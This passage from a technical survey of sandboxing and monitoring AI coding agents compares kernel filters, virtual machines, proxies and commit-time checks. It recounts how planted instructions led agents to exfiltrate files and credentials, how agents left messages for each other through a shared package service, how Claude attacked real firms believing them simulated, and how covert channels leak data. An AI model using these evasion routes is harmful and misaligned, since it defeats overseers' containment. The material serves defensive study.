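Where the check runs also matters. In *Governed MCP*, Son (2026) objects that many safety checks are software libraries inside the agent's own process. They have the same rights as the agent, so the agent's code can skip or change them. Such a library fails Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be tamperproof, however good its rules are.

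### The system call

A check on system calls also covers the scripts and tests that a check on the command's text misses.

An ordinary seccomp filter can't do this alone because it cannot read file names. Linux kernel documentation's *seccomp filter* states that "System call filtering isn't a sandbox". Filtering is meant to reduce the part of the kernel that a program can reach, and sandbox developers are supposed to combine it with other mechanisms. The filter can pass the call to a separate process for a more detailed check, but this introduces the argument races described earlier.

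#### How AgentBouncer decides

AgentBouncer uses such a filter for system calls that involve files, programs, processes or the network. The kernel pauses each call, and AgentBouncer reduces it to an operation, the thing it affects and, for files, whether the program wants to read or write. It then looks for an answer in this order:

1. It checks whether its language model has already decided the same request during this run.
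2. If not, it consults a list of fixed rules. The default list has 60 permissions, for example to run the system's own programs, and no prohibitions.
3. If no rule applies, it checks whether the model has already approved a whole folder that contains the file.
4. If it still has no answer, it asks the model and stores the decision until the run ends.

The model receives the request, the user's task, the current tool call and the agent's stated reason for that call. It judges whether the request is necessary for the task and whether it is safe. It should refuse an unsafe request even if the task seems to need it, and allow a safe request that is clearly necessary. If the need is less clear, the model has to be more certain that the request is safe before allowing it.

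The same request can therefore get different answers. The agent may need to edit the shell's start-up file if the user has asked it to change where the shell looks for programs, but the model should refuse that edit if the task is to update a project's documentation.

When AgentBouncer refuses an action, the program receives an ordinary permission error and can continue. AgentBouncer also tells the agent what it refused and why, so the agent can try something else. By contrast, a monitor that kills the process ends any useful work the process was doing.

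A system call reveals little about a network request, so AgentBouncer blocks every outside connection except those to its own proxy. The proxy decrypts web requests and passes the full address and content to the same decision process. In one test, the model usually let a program read a configuration file but refused every attempt to send the file to an unrelated server.

#### What the tests found

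Joos and Pradel combined 85 harmful goals with ordinary programming tasks taken from real software projects. They tried each goal in four ways: through instructions planted in the task, a malicious tool, a malicious script already on the machine, and harmful code in the project. These are the results for five of the defences they tested:

| Defence | What it examines | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack | Harmless tool calls that failed without an attack |
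|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 99.4% | 71.5% | – |
| Drift | Tool calls | 83.5% | 67.1% | 1.0% |
| AgentSpec | Tool calls | 28.8% | 63.5% | 25.9% |
| LlamaGuard-Tool | Tool calls | 11.5% | 1.2% | 71.6% |
| AgentSentinel | Events on the machine, afterwards | 33.8% | 76.5% | 2.5% |
| AgentBouncer | System calls and network requests, beforehand | 10.6% | 72.9% | 0.25% |

Each task accounts for about 1.2 percentage points, so the small differences in completed tasks between AgentBouncer, AgentSentinel and no defence could be due to chance. The differences in successful attacks are much larger.

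Acting late explains only about a fifth of the attacks that succeeded against AgentSentinel. In 24 of about 115, it detected the harm and killed the process, but only after the attack had taken full effect. It stopped another 37 attacks partway through, which the study did not count as successful. Many of the other successful attacks involved missing information. For example, AgentSentinel receives no event when one program ends another, and it cannot read the content of network requests. It classified the connection as safe in 32 of 100 attacks that used the network, compared with 2 for AgentBouncer. Moving a monitor's check earlier would not by itself supply the missing information.

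Most of AgentBouncer's 36 failures involved a step that is not clearly harmful by itself, such as reading a file that might be sensitive. The model's input also shows that a program is trying to write to a file, but not what it would write. Because the model reads the user's task, instructions planted there can influence it. Attacks that planted instructions in the task succeeded 14.1% of the time, compared with 7.1% for other attacks.

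In runs without an attack, AgentBouncer wrongly refused an operation in 3.4% of harmless tool calls, but few of those calls failed as a result. For instance, a command that lists files looks up the owners' names in a system file. If it can't open that file, it shows the owners' ID numbers instead.

#### What the checks cost

AgentBouncer increased the average time for a task without an attack from 60 to 108 seconds and raised the language model cost by 38%, or about a third of a cent. Of its 28,167 decisions per task, 96.7% came from fixed rules, nearly all the rest from stored decisions, and only 7.8 from the model. Had the model processed every request, each task would have taken 25.5 hours of model time and cost about $13.

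Joos and Pradel also tried AgentBouncer without the model, so that it refused everything the fixed rules did not allow. No attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 8.2% of its tasks and could not save any changes to the source code. A company with repetitive tasks could write more suitable rules, but varied work requires either broader permissions or something that judges individual requests.

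AgentBouncer only partly meets Anderson's requirements. In the tests, it ran in a separate container that the agent's tools could not reach. But nobody can verify a language model in the way Anderson had in mind, and Joos and Pradel say their system gives no formal guarantee.

### Security rules inside the kernel

Landlock is a Linux security module that lets a program give up some of its own rights. *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026) explains that the program lists the kinds of access to restrict and the exceptions it needs. The kernel refuses all other access of those kinds. The program cannot remove the restrictions later, and every process it starts inherits them.

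Before running a command from the agent, a harness could use Landlock to let the command read the system's programs and read and write the project's files, but not open any network connection. These limits would also apply to any script the command starts, and to anything that script starts. Unlike fanotify's permission events, Landlock can stop a command from creating, deleting or renaming files.

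In the running example, a Landlock rule could make the folder with the unrelated source file read-only, if the developer knew in advance that the repair would not involve that folder. Landlock could also block the network port that the database uses. It could not let the agent read a table while preventing it from deleting one, because both operations use the same connection. Its network rules cover ports rather than addresses, so a rule that allows the agent to use port 443, the port for most secure websites, lets it connect to any server on that port.

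Landlock's documentation lists other limits:

- It cannot yet restrict some operations, such as changing a file's owner or access rights.
- Files that a process opened before it applied the restrictions remain open to it.
- Some container systems combine several folders into one, and a rule for one of the original folders does not apply to the combined folder.
- Older kernels support fewer kinds of restriction.

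Because of the last limit, Salaün recommends that programs use whatever restrictions the kernel supports. This makes sense when an application uses Landlock for some protection against its own bugs. But a harness that depends on Landlock to contain an agent should not start if a restriction it needs is missing.

### The boundary of a virtual machine

Programs in an ordinary container share the host computer's kernel. gVisor, which Google developed, adds a layer between the programs and that kernel. Docker explains that a component called the Sentry intercepts every system call and handles it with its own version of Linux's file, memory and network functions. The Sentry uses the host's kernel only when necessary, through a small set of restricted calls.

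A virtual machine goes further and has its own complete kernel. The hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, gives it simulated hardware and isolates it from the host. According to the University of Cambridge's *Docker sandboxes for agentic AI*, a coding agent in this kind of sandbox can use the project it was started in and, within limits, the network. It cannot reach the host's other files or processes, or any passwords the user has not passed in. When the user signs in to Claude from inside the sandbox, the login token stays on the host.

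The boundary works even if nobody recognises a command as harmful, because a program inside the machine cannot delete a folder that is not available there. But it does not protect the project files that the agent is allowed to change.

### The network proxy

A proxy can check only the requests that pass through it, so another layer has to block every other route. AgentBouncer uses the system call check for this, while a virtual machine can be set up with the proxy as its only connection. Pirch and colleagues call for the same limits on web browsing, email, messaging, shell commands and other tools, since restricting one is of little use if another remains open. Of the four general-purpose agents they examined, only Nvidia's NemoClaw filtered the network this thoroughly.

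AgentBouncer's proxy can read web requests, but for other kinds of connection its model receives only the destination and port. Many databases use their own protocols, so the proxy cannot distinguish a command that reads a table from one that deletes it. The model might still recognise the deletion if the command appears in the tool call, but not if the tool call runs a script that contains it. To cover this case, the company needs a proxy that can parse the database's protocol, or a database account without permission to delete tables.

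A proxy also has to do more than check the destination, because an agent can misuse a service that it has permission to contact.

### Anthropic's three arrangements

Anthropic combines these layers differently in three products, depending on what the agent needs to reach and who uses it.

In claude.ai, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. The code cannot reach the user's computer, so it can do little damage there, but Claude also loses its files when the session ends. The container mainly protects Anthropic's systems and keeps customers' data separate.

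**An operating-system sandbox for Claude Code.** Claude Code runs on the developer's own machine. Its sandbox uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, which restrict what a process can access. By default, the agent can read files and write within its workspace, but it cannot use the network. Permission prompts fell by 84% after Anthropic introduced the sandbox, because the agent no longer had to ask about actions within these limits. This figure doesn't measure how much harm the sandbox prevented, though fewer prompts may make it easier for developers to pay attention to those that remain.

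The network restriction would stop the upload in the running example even if the agent had read the key. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher persuaded an employee to give Claude Code a set of instructions that included sending cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the request came from the user, safeguards based on intent had nothing suspicious to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would work in such a case.

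These limits have a built-in exception. A process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command, and a planted instruction or a careless approval can lead it to run one without restrictions.

Anthropic uses a full virtual machine for Claude Cowork because many users cannot judge a shell command, and it wanted a boundary that did not depend on their approval. The machine contains only the folder the user has chosen and Claude's settings folder. Users can share a folder as read-only, with write access but no right to delete, or with full write access.

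At first, Cowork's whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and no process outside it could grant exceptions. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working. Anthropic therefore moved the agent's control loop outside and left only code execution inside. It also moved locally installed tools outside, partly because some of them need to work with other programs on the computer. The virtual machine no longer limits what those tools do, so the user or the company's administrator has to decide which ones to trust.

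The virtual machine also made monitoring harder. Companies often run security software to detect suspicious activity on employees' computers, but this software cannot monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. To monitor Cowork live, a company has to run a monitor inside the virtual machine or have the machine send out events as they occur.

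### Counting the paths

Complete mediation requires a check on every path, so a designer first has to know how many paths there are. Son tried to count them for Governed MCP, a gateway that checks an agent's tool calls. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The gateway is part of the kernel of Anima OS, an experimental operating system that Son wrote.

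An early version of the paper claimed that the gateway covered all 123 paths from an agent to the system. For a revision in July 2026, Son built a new test that listed the paths again, and withdrew the claim. The new count found 59 paths, of which the gateway checks 43:

| Type of path | Total | Checked | No check needed | Check missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions for agents' programs | 18 | 15 | 3 | 0 |
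| MCP tools | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| System calls | 21 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| **All paths** | **59** | **43** | **10** | **6** |

Ten paths need no check because they only read harmless information or do not reach anything the gateway protects. Of the other 49, the gateway covers 43, or 88%. The remaining six store or retrieve data, or pass messages, and Son plans to add checks for them later.

The gateway would not necessarily stop 88% of harmful actions, because an agent that uses one of the six unchecked paths may use it every time. The count is more useful as a list of what to fix, and others can use it to check the claim. But it covers only the paths Son knew to look for. It leaves out flaws in the kernel, for example, and depends on the software that separates the agents' programs from the kernel working correctly.

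The gateway can also make the wrong decision about a call it checks. Son labelled 37 of 101 tool calls as dangerous and tested the gateway on all 101. It blocked 30 of the dangerous calls and 9 of the 64 harmless ones. Without the language model that classifies each call by its meaning, it blocked 10 of the dangerous calls. If the model is unavailable, the gateway blocks all tool calls.

The model takes about 0.36 seconds per decision, which is acceptable for a tool call. At that rate, checking each of the roughly 28,000 requests in an average AgentBouncer task would take nearly three hours.

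Anima OS's kernel has about 194,000 lines of code, and a flaw in any of them might let an agent bypass the gateway. Since a line of code usually compiles to several instructions, the kernel is probably larger than GCOS III, which Anderson already considered too large to verify.

### When a trusted component fails

Each of these layers replaces trust in the agent with trust in another piece of software, and a reference monitor's guarantee holds only if that software works. For example, if a flaw lets the agent control the kernel, even correct Landlock rules no longer protect anything.

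Pillar Security's *Your AI agent will run untrusted code now what* compares what different kinds of sandbox depend on. A flaw in the host's kernel can break the boundary of an ordinary container. gVisor exposes less of that kernel to the agent, but security then depends on gVisor's own code. In a virtual machine, an agent that exploits a flaw in the machine's kernel must still get past the hypervisor to reach the host. Anthropic designed two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms to hold even if the agent gains full control inside the virtual machine.

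Additional layers help most when they do not depend on the same component. A seccomp filter and a set of Landlock rules run in the same kernel, so one flaw there could disable both, but a virtual machine around them would remain in place.

In Anthropic's experience, the weakest part of a sandbox has usually been software Anthropic wrote itself. The hypervisor, seccomp and gVisor, which had withstood years of attacks on other systems before anyone used them for agents, proved dependable. Anthropic's own network proxy failed, letting data leave through a service on its list of permitted destinations. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through Artifactory, a package service that their sandboxes had to trust. A sandbox review should therefore cover every proxy and internal service the agent can contact, starting with the newest.

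## Harm done through permitted actions

Even a sandbox that works correctly enforces only the policy it is given, and a useful coding agent needs a broad one. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* points out that coding agents run command-line tools with the same permissions as the user. A sandbox can narrow these permissions, but an agent that repairs a build still has to edit source files, run programs and download packages. *Forget the sandbox* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the access agents need can let them take unintended actions without breaking out of their sandboxes.

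### Data that left through an approved destination

An outside party reported a case of this kind to Anthropic. Claude Cowork's virtual machine has a list of internet destinations that code inside it may contact. The list includes Anthropic's API, which programs use to access Claude, because Cowork needs it to run.

In the reported case, a file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions. Claude followed them and uploaded other files from the folder to an outsider's account on Anthropic's service. The sandbox's network proxy allowed the upload, as it was designed to, because the service was on its list of permitted destinations.

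The proxy checked the request, as complete mediation requires. The fault was in the policy, which specified where data could go but not whose account could receive it.

Anthropic, which had thought of the list of allowed destinations as a filter, now suggests treating each entry as a grant of capabilities, because allowing a destination also allows every function the agent can reach there. Anthropic's service, for example, answers requests to Claude but also stores files for anyone with an account. A company that allows a code-hosting site so that its agent can download packages may also have let it publish files there.

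Anthropic fixed the problem with a proxy that passes a request to Anthropic's service only if it carries the session token issued to the virtual machine, so a request with another account's key no longer gets through. The proxy has to run inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from any other customer's.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) describes a similar gap in an agent that handled gym reservations. The agent's permission limited which function it could call, but not whose reservation it could change. CoSAI recommends tying every action to who is acting, what they are doing, what they are acting on, and under what conditions. If one agent passes work to another, the second should never receive more authority than the first.

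#### When the account is correct too

In the running example, suppose the company has an account with the diagnostic service and has put it on its list. The agent uploads the error log to the company's own account, as the developer has often done. The upload is harmful only because this log contains the cloud key, which the service's staff can now read.

| What the rule checks | Ordinary log to the company's account | Ordinary log to an outsider's account | Log containing a key to the company's account |
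|---|---|---|---|
| Destination | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Destination and account | Allowed | Refused | Allowed |
| Destination, account and content | Allowed | Refused | Refused, if the check recognises the key |

Content checks work fairly well for keys with a standard format. It is much harder to write a rule that recognises a confidential business plan or a customer's medical history.

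### The same action in different circumstances

The command that deletes a table of test data may be identical to one that deletes customer records. In the running example, the agent wrongly treats the table as test data. A judge that sees the agent's explanation and the same misleading table name may well make the same mistake. To catch it, the judge needs information that the agent lacked, such as a count of recent orders in the table.

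Anthropic's security tests show how a false belief can make an action look legitimate. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, discussed Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs, which found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude broke into the systems of real organisations. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a partner. Claude treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise. It targeted one company because a fictional company in the test had the same name.

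A model checking these actions against the instructions would probably have approved them, because the task was to attack the simulated systems. A network rule blocking internet access would have stopped them without any judgement about what Claude intended.

The mistake can also come from the user. In Anthropic's February 2026 exercise, an employee unknowingly gave Claude Code harmful instructions. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same.

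### Predicting what code will do

A judge that examines a script before it runs also faces a mathematical limit. Suppose a checker could always decide correctly whether any given script would ever delete the customer table. Take any program *P* that has no access to the table, and write a script that runs *P* and then deletes the table. The script deletes the table only if *P* finishes, so the checker could also decide, for every *P*, whether *P* ever finishes. Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no program can do this. In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to nearly every question about what a program computes.

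The result rules out a checker that is right about every script. A checker can still be right about most scripts, and it can refuse any it cannot classify, though it will then refuse some harmless ones. The proof does not strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is limited, but they have far too many possible states for a checker to search them all.

An interceptor at the system call or the database does not have to predict what a script will do. It can let the script run and block a deletion if the script attempts one. But whether it should block the deletion depends on whether the company wants that particular deletion, which no analysis of the script can determine.

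### Files that a trusted program runs later

An agent may also be allowed to write a file that does no harm until another program uses it. *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran* (Miner, 2026) discusses research that Pillar Security published in July 2026, in which an agent stayed in its sandbox and wrote a file that a trusted program later ran. Both the agent and the program had permission for what they did, so neither step looks like a violation to a monitor that checks each one separately.

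Programmers call a trusted program a confused deputy when it uses its own rights on behalf of someone who does not have them. In the running example, the developer's tools run outside the agent's sandbox, where they may have access to the cloud account and the customer database.

A monitor could record every file the agent writes and stop programs outside the sandbox from running those files until the developer has reviewed them. This rule is a safety property in Schneider's sense, so a monitor can enforce it. But people use coding agents to produce code that other computers will run. If the repair succeeds, the company will eventually run the agent's changes on its own servers, and somebody must first decide that they are safe. Testing the code in another sandbox only postpones that decision.

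### The confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson asked how a customer could run someone else's program on confidential data and be sure the program would not pass the data to anyone else. For a coding agent, the company is the customer, and the agent and everything it runs are the program.

Lampson divides the ways in which a program might leak data into three groups:

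- **Storage channels.** The program writes the data somewhere that another program can read it, such as a shared file.
- **Legitimate channels.** The program hides the data in something that it is supposed to send. Lampson's example is the bill for its services.
- **Covert channels.** The program uses something that nobody designed to carry information. For instance, it might vary how heavily it loads the computer while another program measures the load.

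The Cowork upload went through a legitimate channel, since the virtual machine needed to contact Anthropic's service. OpenAI's agents used a storage channel, Artifactory, to leave each other messages.

Covert channels are usually slow. Suppose that a program can change the load on a shared machine once a second, and that an observer reads each change as a 0 or a 1. If the observer never makes a mistake, a 256-bit key takes 256 seconds, or just over four minutes. If the observer misreads a fraction *e* of the signals at random, the highest rate for reliable communication falls from *r* signals per second to

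*C* = *r* × (1 − *H*(*e*)) bits per second,

where *H*(*e*) = −*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*). At an error rate of 10%, *C* is about 0.53 bits per second, so the key takes at least eight minutes. A database of one gigabyte would take about 250 years even without errors. Covert channels therefore threaten short secrets much more than large collections of data.

The simplest solution Lampson considers is total isolation, in which the confined program cannot call any other program. A coding agent would be of little use under this rule. If the program needs to call others, they must be trustworthy or confined too. The customer must also control everything the program puts into its legitimate and covert channels. For example, the bill could be fixed, and the system could make the program use the computer at a steady rate.

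Such measures can take a lot of resources, and Lampson mentions the less demanding option of accepting some leakage but limiting its rate. For most companies, covert channels are probably less of a concern than the channels they have opened on purpose, because an agent that can upload a whole file to an approved service has no need to send it one bit at a time.

### How well people and models judge actions

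If fixed rules cannot separate wanted actions from unwanted ones, a person or a model has to judge individual requests. Anthropic has published figures for human users and for a model, but the figures measure different things.

Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests, according to usage data that the tool sends to Anthropic. This figure does not show how often users judged wrongly, because Anthropic does not say how many of the requests were harmful. If 98% were harmless, users who judged every request correctly would have approved 98%. Anthropic's observation that people pay less attention as requests accumulate is better evidence that approval is a weak safeguard.

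Claude Code's auto mode stops roughly 83% of overeager actions, in which the agent goes beyond what the user wanted. It also blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. In its account of how it contains Claude, Anthropic does not describe the test behind these estimates or say how many actions the test included.

Suppose that 10 of an agent's 1,000 commands are overeager. On these figures, auto mode would stop about eight of them and would also block about four of the 990 harmless ones. That is a low price for the protection. But the chance of stopping all ten, if the errors were independent, is only

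0.83¹⁰ ≈ 16%.

Anthropic therefore describes auto mode as one layer of protection inside a sandbox and not as a substitute for one.

The 83% applies to an agent that oversteps by itself, so it does not measure how auto mode performs against an attacker. In August 2026, after Anthropic had made auto mode the default, Willison reported on an attack found by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who said it worked 80% of the time. In a few runs, Claude noticed the harmful process and tried to end it, but auto mode refused the command. Rehberger recommended running unattended agents in a sandbox with limited network access, monitoring them, and keeping passwords and keys away from them.

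The agent's own model can refuse to follow planted instructions, but it is also more likely to fail when attackers can try repeatedly. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in roughly 0.1% of single attempts. When they had 100 attempts and could adapt their approach, they succeeded in about 5–6% of cases.

### Green's question about sandboxing

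Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, published *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* on 30 September 2026. He says he is mostly refereeing other people's arguments. He starts from OpenAI's July incident, in which Artifactory was the only network service the agents were allowed to use.

Green criticises OpenAI's security as well as its agents' behaviour. He notes that when staff rebuilt the Artifactory server in July, they did not patch a Linux kernel flaw that had been public for weeks.

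The security expert Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison quotes, thinks a freely available model from 2025 with the right software around it could have done much the same in most networks, and that the incident is surprising only to people who assumed OpenAI had better sandboxes. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) write in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that the AI safety community has instead largely treated the incidents as a crisis of alignment, the effort to give AI systems the aims that people intend. Better sandboxes would prevent most such incidents if Ptacek is right, but if the main problem is the agents' aims, an agent in a better sandbox could still misuse whatever access its work requires.

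Green also points out that the instructions the agents left on Artifactory changed what agents in other sandboxes did. Green compares this to a computer worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next. Such a worm needs text that takes control of an agent, and an agent that passes the text on. Green thinks personal agents that share email, chat messages and documents would provide both.

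Instructions that copy themselves from one agent to another, like a computer worm, can spread entirely through permitted actions. One agent writes to a document that it may edit, and another reads a document that it may read. Isolating each agent more strictly does not help if both need the document. Green acknowledges that nobody has yet seen such a worm outside tests, although OpenAI researchers have released evidence that models will pass on such instructions.

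A company can reduce this risk by giving agents fewer shared places to write. For example, if agents could download packages from the shared service but not store anything there, they couldn't use it to leave each other messages. Agents that have to work together on the same documents would still be exposed to the risk.

### Narrower permissions and absent credentials

Giving the agent fewer rights from the start makes many harmful actions impossible, without anyone having to judge its intent. Saltzer and Schroeder called this least privilege, the principle that every program and user should have only the rights their job requires. It is also the first of ten principles in the report on agents that accompanies Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026*.

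#### Keeping keys outside the sandbox

Willison describes a way to let an agent use a key that it never receives, which the hosted service Deno Sandbox introduced in February 2026:

1. The developer gives the real key to the sandbox service and lists the destinations where it may be used.
2. Inside the sandbox, programs find a placeholder, a meaningless string of characters, where the key would normally be.
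3. When a program sends a request, it includes the placeholder.
4. A proxy outside the sandbox checks the destination and, if it is on the list, replaces the placeholder with the real key.

If the agent uploads a log containing the placeholder, the recipient cannot use it as a credential. Willison and the research lab Prime Radiant released sandbox software in November 2026 that can replace credentials in a similar way.

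The method protects the key but doesn't stop the agent from misusing the access it gives. An agent that may send requests to the cloud service can still delete the company's servers there if the key allows it, so the key also needs narrow rights. Claude Cowork applies both measures by keeping the user's credentials on the host and giving the virtual machine a token with limited rights for that session. The token can be revoked without affecting the user's own login.

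#### What remains in the running example

| Act | Narrower permission | Harm that is still possible |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Overwriting a source file | Write access only to the folders that the repair concerns | Damage to files in those folders |
| (b) Deleting a database table | A database account that can only read | Leaking records that the agent reads |
| (c) Sending out a credential | A placeholder instead of the real key, and logs with any keys removed | Misuse of the cloud service through the proxy |

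The logs need separate attention because the company's build server may have written the real key into them before the agent started work. The read-only account is probably the most valuable change because it removes the risk to the table whether the agent is mistaken, manipulated or following a careless request. Anthropic notes that a company can use an agent much more widely if the agent can only read a database.

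#### The work of keeping permissions narrow

Narrow permissions take effort to set up, and people tend to widen them again. *Narrow and high* (Saxton, 2026) describes an audit of a home system in which agents used 17 tool servers, programs that each offer an agent a limited set of operations. Only one met the standard Saxton had written for them. The other 16 had gone back to using the shell, because allowing a shell command was always quicker than building a proper tool. This is one person's system, but companies with tight deadlines have the same incentive.

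An agent can be given a tool that only restarts a particular server without anyone having to judge the agent's intent. A shell on that server would let the agent do anything its account allows. Narrow tools are worth building for dangerous, frequent operations such as changing a database, but they are less practical for programming because nobody can list in advance every edit a repair might need. Permission to edit the faulty file allows both the correct repair and a change that makes the program compile but charges customers twice.

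## Holding back or undoing an agent's effects

A sandbox can let an agent work on a copy of the developer's files and pass the agent's changes to the real files only after a check. The agent can use its edits in the copy immediately. A change kept back this way is called a held effect. As in after-the-fact monitoring, the check comes after the agent acts, but before anything outside the copy has changed.

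A monitor has more evidence if it waits before deciding whether to allow an action. Suppose an agent sets up a project using a web guide whose steps include installing a script that the version-control system Git will run whenever someone saves a new version. Many projects use such scripts, so refusing them all would block a lot of legitimate work. In an example from Hempel and colleagues, the script tries to send out the developer's private key the first time it runs. A monitor that has to allow or block the script as soon as the agent writes it has no sign of this. If the monitor instead keeps the script out of the real project while the agent continues, it can block the attempt to send the key and then discard the script.

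### How Kairos works

Hempel and colleagues built Kairos to do this. They assume that an attacker controls some of what the agent reads, such as a web page or a project file, and knows Kairos's design and rules. The attacker cannot change the user's task, the rules or the host computer. Their work does not cover covert channels or escapes from the virtual machine.

Kairos handles the agent's effects in these steps:

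1. The agent runs in a virtual machine with only three ways out: the project folder, the network and the user's terminal. Kairos runs outside the machine and receives everything that crosses. A tool call and a script both reach it as file operations or network requests.
2. Kairos applies a short policy to each effect. It refuses whatever a rule forbids. It releases an effect if the values that steer it, such as a web address, come from a source listed as trusted, and the destination may receive the data. It defers all other effects.
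3. Kairos stages deferred file changes in a separate layer that only the agent can see. A deferred request that would change something on another computer waits at a proxy, and the agent gets a stand-in reply.
4. The agent continues. Kairos holds its next effects together with the deferred one, because they may build on it.
5. Kairos has to settle the held effects by the end of the task, or sooner if, for example, the agent is about to send out something based on a stand-in reply. A separate language model without tools reviews the user's task, the agent's actions so far and the origin of each doubtful value.
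6. If the model approves, Kairos applies the file changes and sends the waiting requests. If the model refuses or gives an unreadable answer, Kairos discards them.
7. After a refusal, Kairos tells the agent which effects did not happen and that the rest of the task still stands. The agent should repeat an effect only if the task explicitly requires it.

Kairos can discard the agent's changes but not its memory of them, so without this notice the agent might continue as if a refused upload had succeeded.

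#### Why the check waits

In database design, the commit is the point at which changes become permanent. Hempel and colleagues prefer to check an agent's actions at that point because whether an action is harmful often depends on what follows it. They also argue that an irreversible decision should wait as long as waiting has no downside, and that checking at commit takes less work when most actions are harmless.

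To test this, they ran a strict version of Kairos that immediately refused everything the policy could not approve. It stopped about as many attacks, but the share of tasks completed without an attack fell from 85.1% to 42.7%.

The monitor that Solko-Breslin and colleagues describe predicts, before each tool call runs, the state it would lead to and decides whether to allow it. This works better for tools with predictable effects than for scripts.

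#### Tests and costs

Hempel and colleagues tested Kairos on three sets of simulated tasks with planted instructions. One set, AgentDyn, has open-ended tasks, and another, AutoDojo, has an attacker that rewrites the planted instructions after each failure.

| Test | Successful attacks without a defence | Successful attacks with Kairos | Harmless tasks completed without a defence | Harmless tasks completed with Kairos |
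|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 47.0% | 2.7% | 82.7% | 85.1% |
| AgentDyn | 37.8% | 1.7% | 53.3% | 51.7% |
| AutoDojo | 52.4% | 8.8% | 66.7% | 65.3% |

CaMeL, a defence that fixes the agent's plan in advance, allowed even fewer attacks on AgentDojo (0.2%), but the agent completed only 38.0% of the harmless tasks. The attacks that still worked against Kairos on AutoDojo occurred in tasks where the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the reviewing model mistook the attacker's instructions in that document for the user's own.

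The three tests evaluated Kairos's decisions but not its virtual machine. The tools were simulated, so the researchers had to translate each tool call into an event for Kairos and label which tools were reversible. They ran each configuration only once.

The policy released 83% of effects on AgentDojo's harmless tasks without calling the model. Kairos used 17.7% more tokens on those tasks and 33.6% more under attack. It added about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 milliseconds to each network request, so a build with 10,000 file operations would take about 19 seconds longer.

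### Holding, undoing and compensating

If nobody held back an effect, it may still be possible to undo it. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for exact restoration. There must be a complete record of the earlier state, the person or agent responsible must be able to write that state back without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the changed state. If exact restoration is impossible, the remaining option is compensation, a further action that makes up for the effect, such as cancelling a mistaken order.

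The three acts in the running example differ in which of these is possible:

| Act | Can a safeguard hold it? | Can someone undo it? | What could compensate for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Overwriting a source file | Yes, in a copy of the project | Yes, from an earlier version | Usually unnecessary |
| (b) Deleting a database table | Yes, if the command waits at a proxy or runs in an open transaction | Only up to the last backup | Re-entering lost orders from emails or payment records |
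| (c) Sending out a credential | Only if the agent can continue without the service's answer | No | Revoking the key and checking how anyone has used it |

### What the usual methods restore

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Where the outcome was known, recovery was easy in 31% of cases, took substantial effort in 29%, and was partly or wholly impossible in 40%. People are probably more likely to report a permanent loss than one they fixed in a minute, so the share of permanent losses in everyday use may be lower.

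| Method | What it restores | What it does not restore |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | The chosen files as they were at one moment | Work done since then, and anything sent to other computers |
| Version control | Saved versions of the files it tracks | Unsaved versions, ignored files and files outside the project |
| Database transaction | All changes made in the transaction, until the commit | Committed changes, and effects outside the database |
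| File journal with old contents | Each recorded change, one at a time | Changes it does not cover, and secrets the agent has read |

#### Snapshots

*Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) describes software that copies the project before any command that might change it. The software restores the copy if the command ends with an error and discards it if the command succeeds. If an agent overwrote the wrong file without causing an error, there would therefore be no copy to restore. Installing a package in a 250-megabyte project took 6.5 seconds with the software and 4.7 seconds without it.

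Restoring files does not reset programs that have already loaded the changed versions. *DeltaBox* (2026) presents a sandbox that restores files and the memory of running programs together within milliseconds.

Restoring a snapshot can also undo changes the agent didn't make. In one experiment by Waghmare and Sufi, an agent edited a file and another writer then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the whole file erased the other writer's work in all four test files. A merge that compared the original, the agent's version and the current version removed only the agent's edit. When both edits were on the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

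#### Version control

Git does not record files that the developer has told it to ignore, and Zhong and colleagues note that these are often the sensitive ones. Undoing a saved version can also remove the wrong one. In a test by Waghmare and Sufi, a colleague saved a version after the agent had saved one, and the usual undo command removed the colleague's version from the project's history and kept the agent's. A check that left the history unchanged unless the agent's version was still the latest prevented this.

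#### Database transactions

A transaction could hold back the table deletion in the running example. The agent would continue as if the table were gone, while other users still had it, until a check committed the deletion or rolled it back. This works in PostgreSQL, which can roll back the deletion of a table, but not in MySQL, which makes it permanent immediately. An open transaction can also lock the table, so other users may have to wait for the check.

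Rollback also requires the agent's tool to leave the transaction open. Waghmare and Sufi tested a tool for the SQLite database that committed each update before it replied, so a later rollback could not undo it. They could still reverse an update if they had saved the old values, but their procedure did nothing if someone had since changed the same row.

#### File journals

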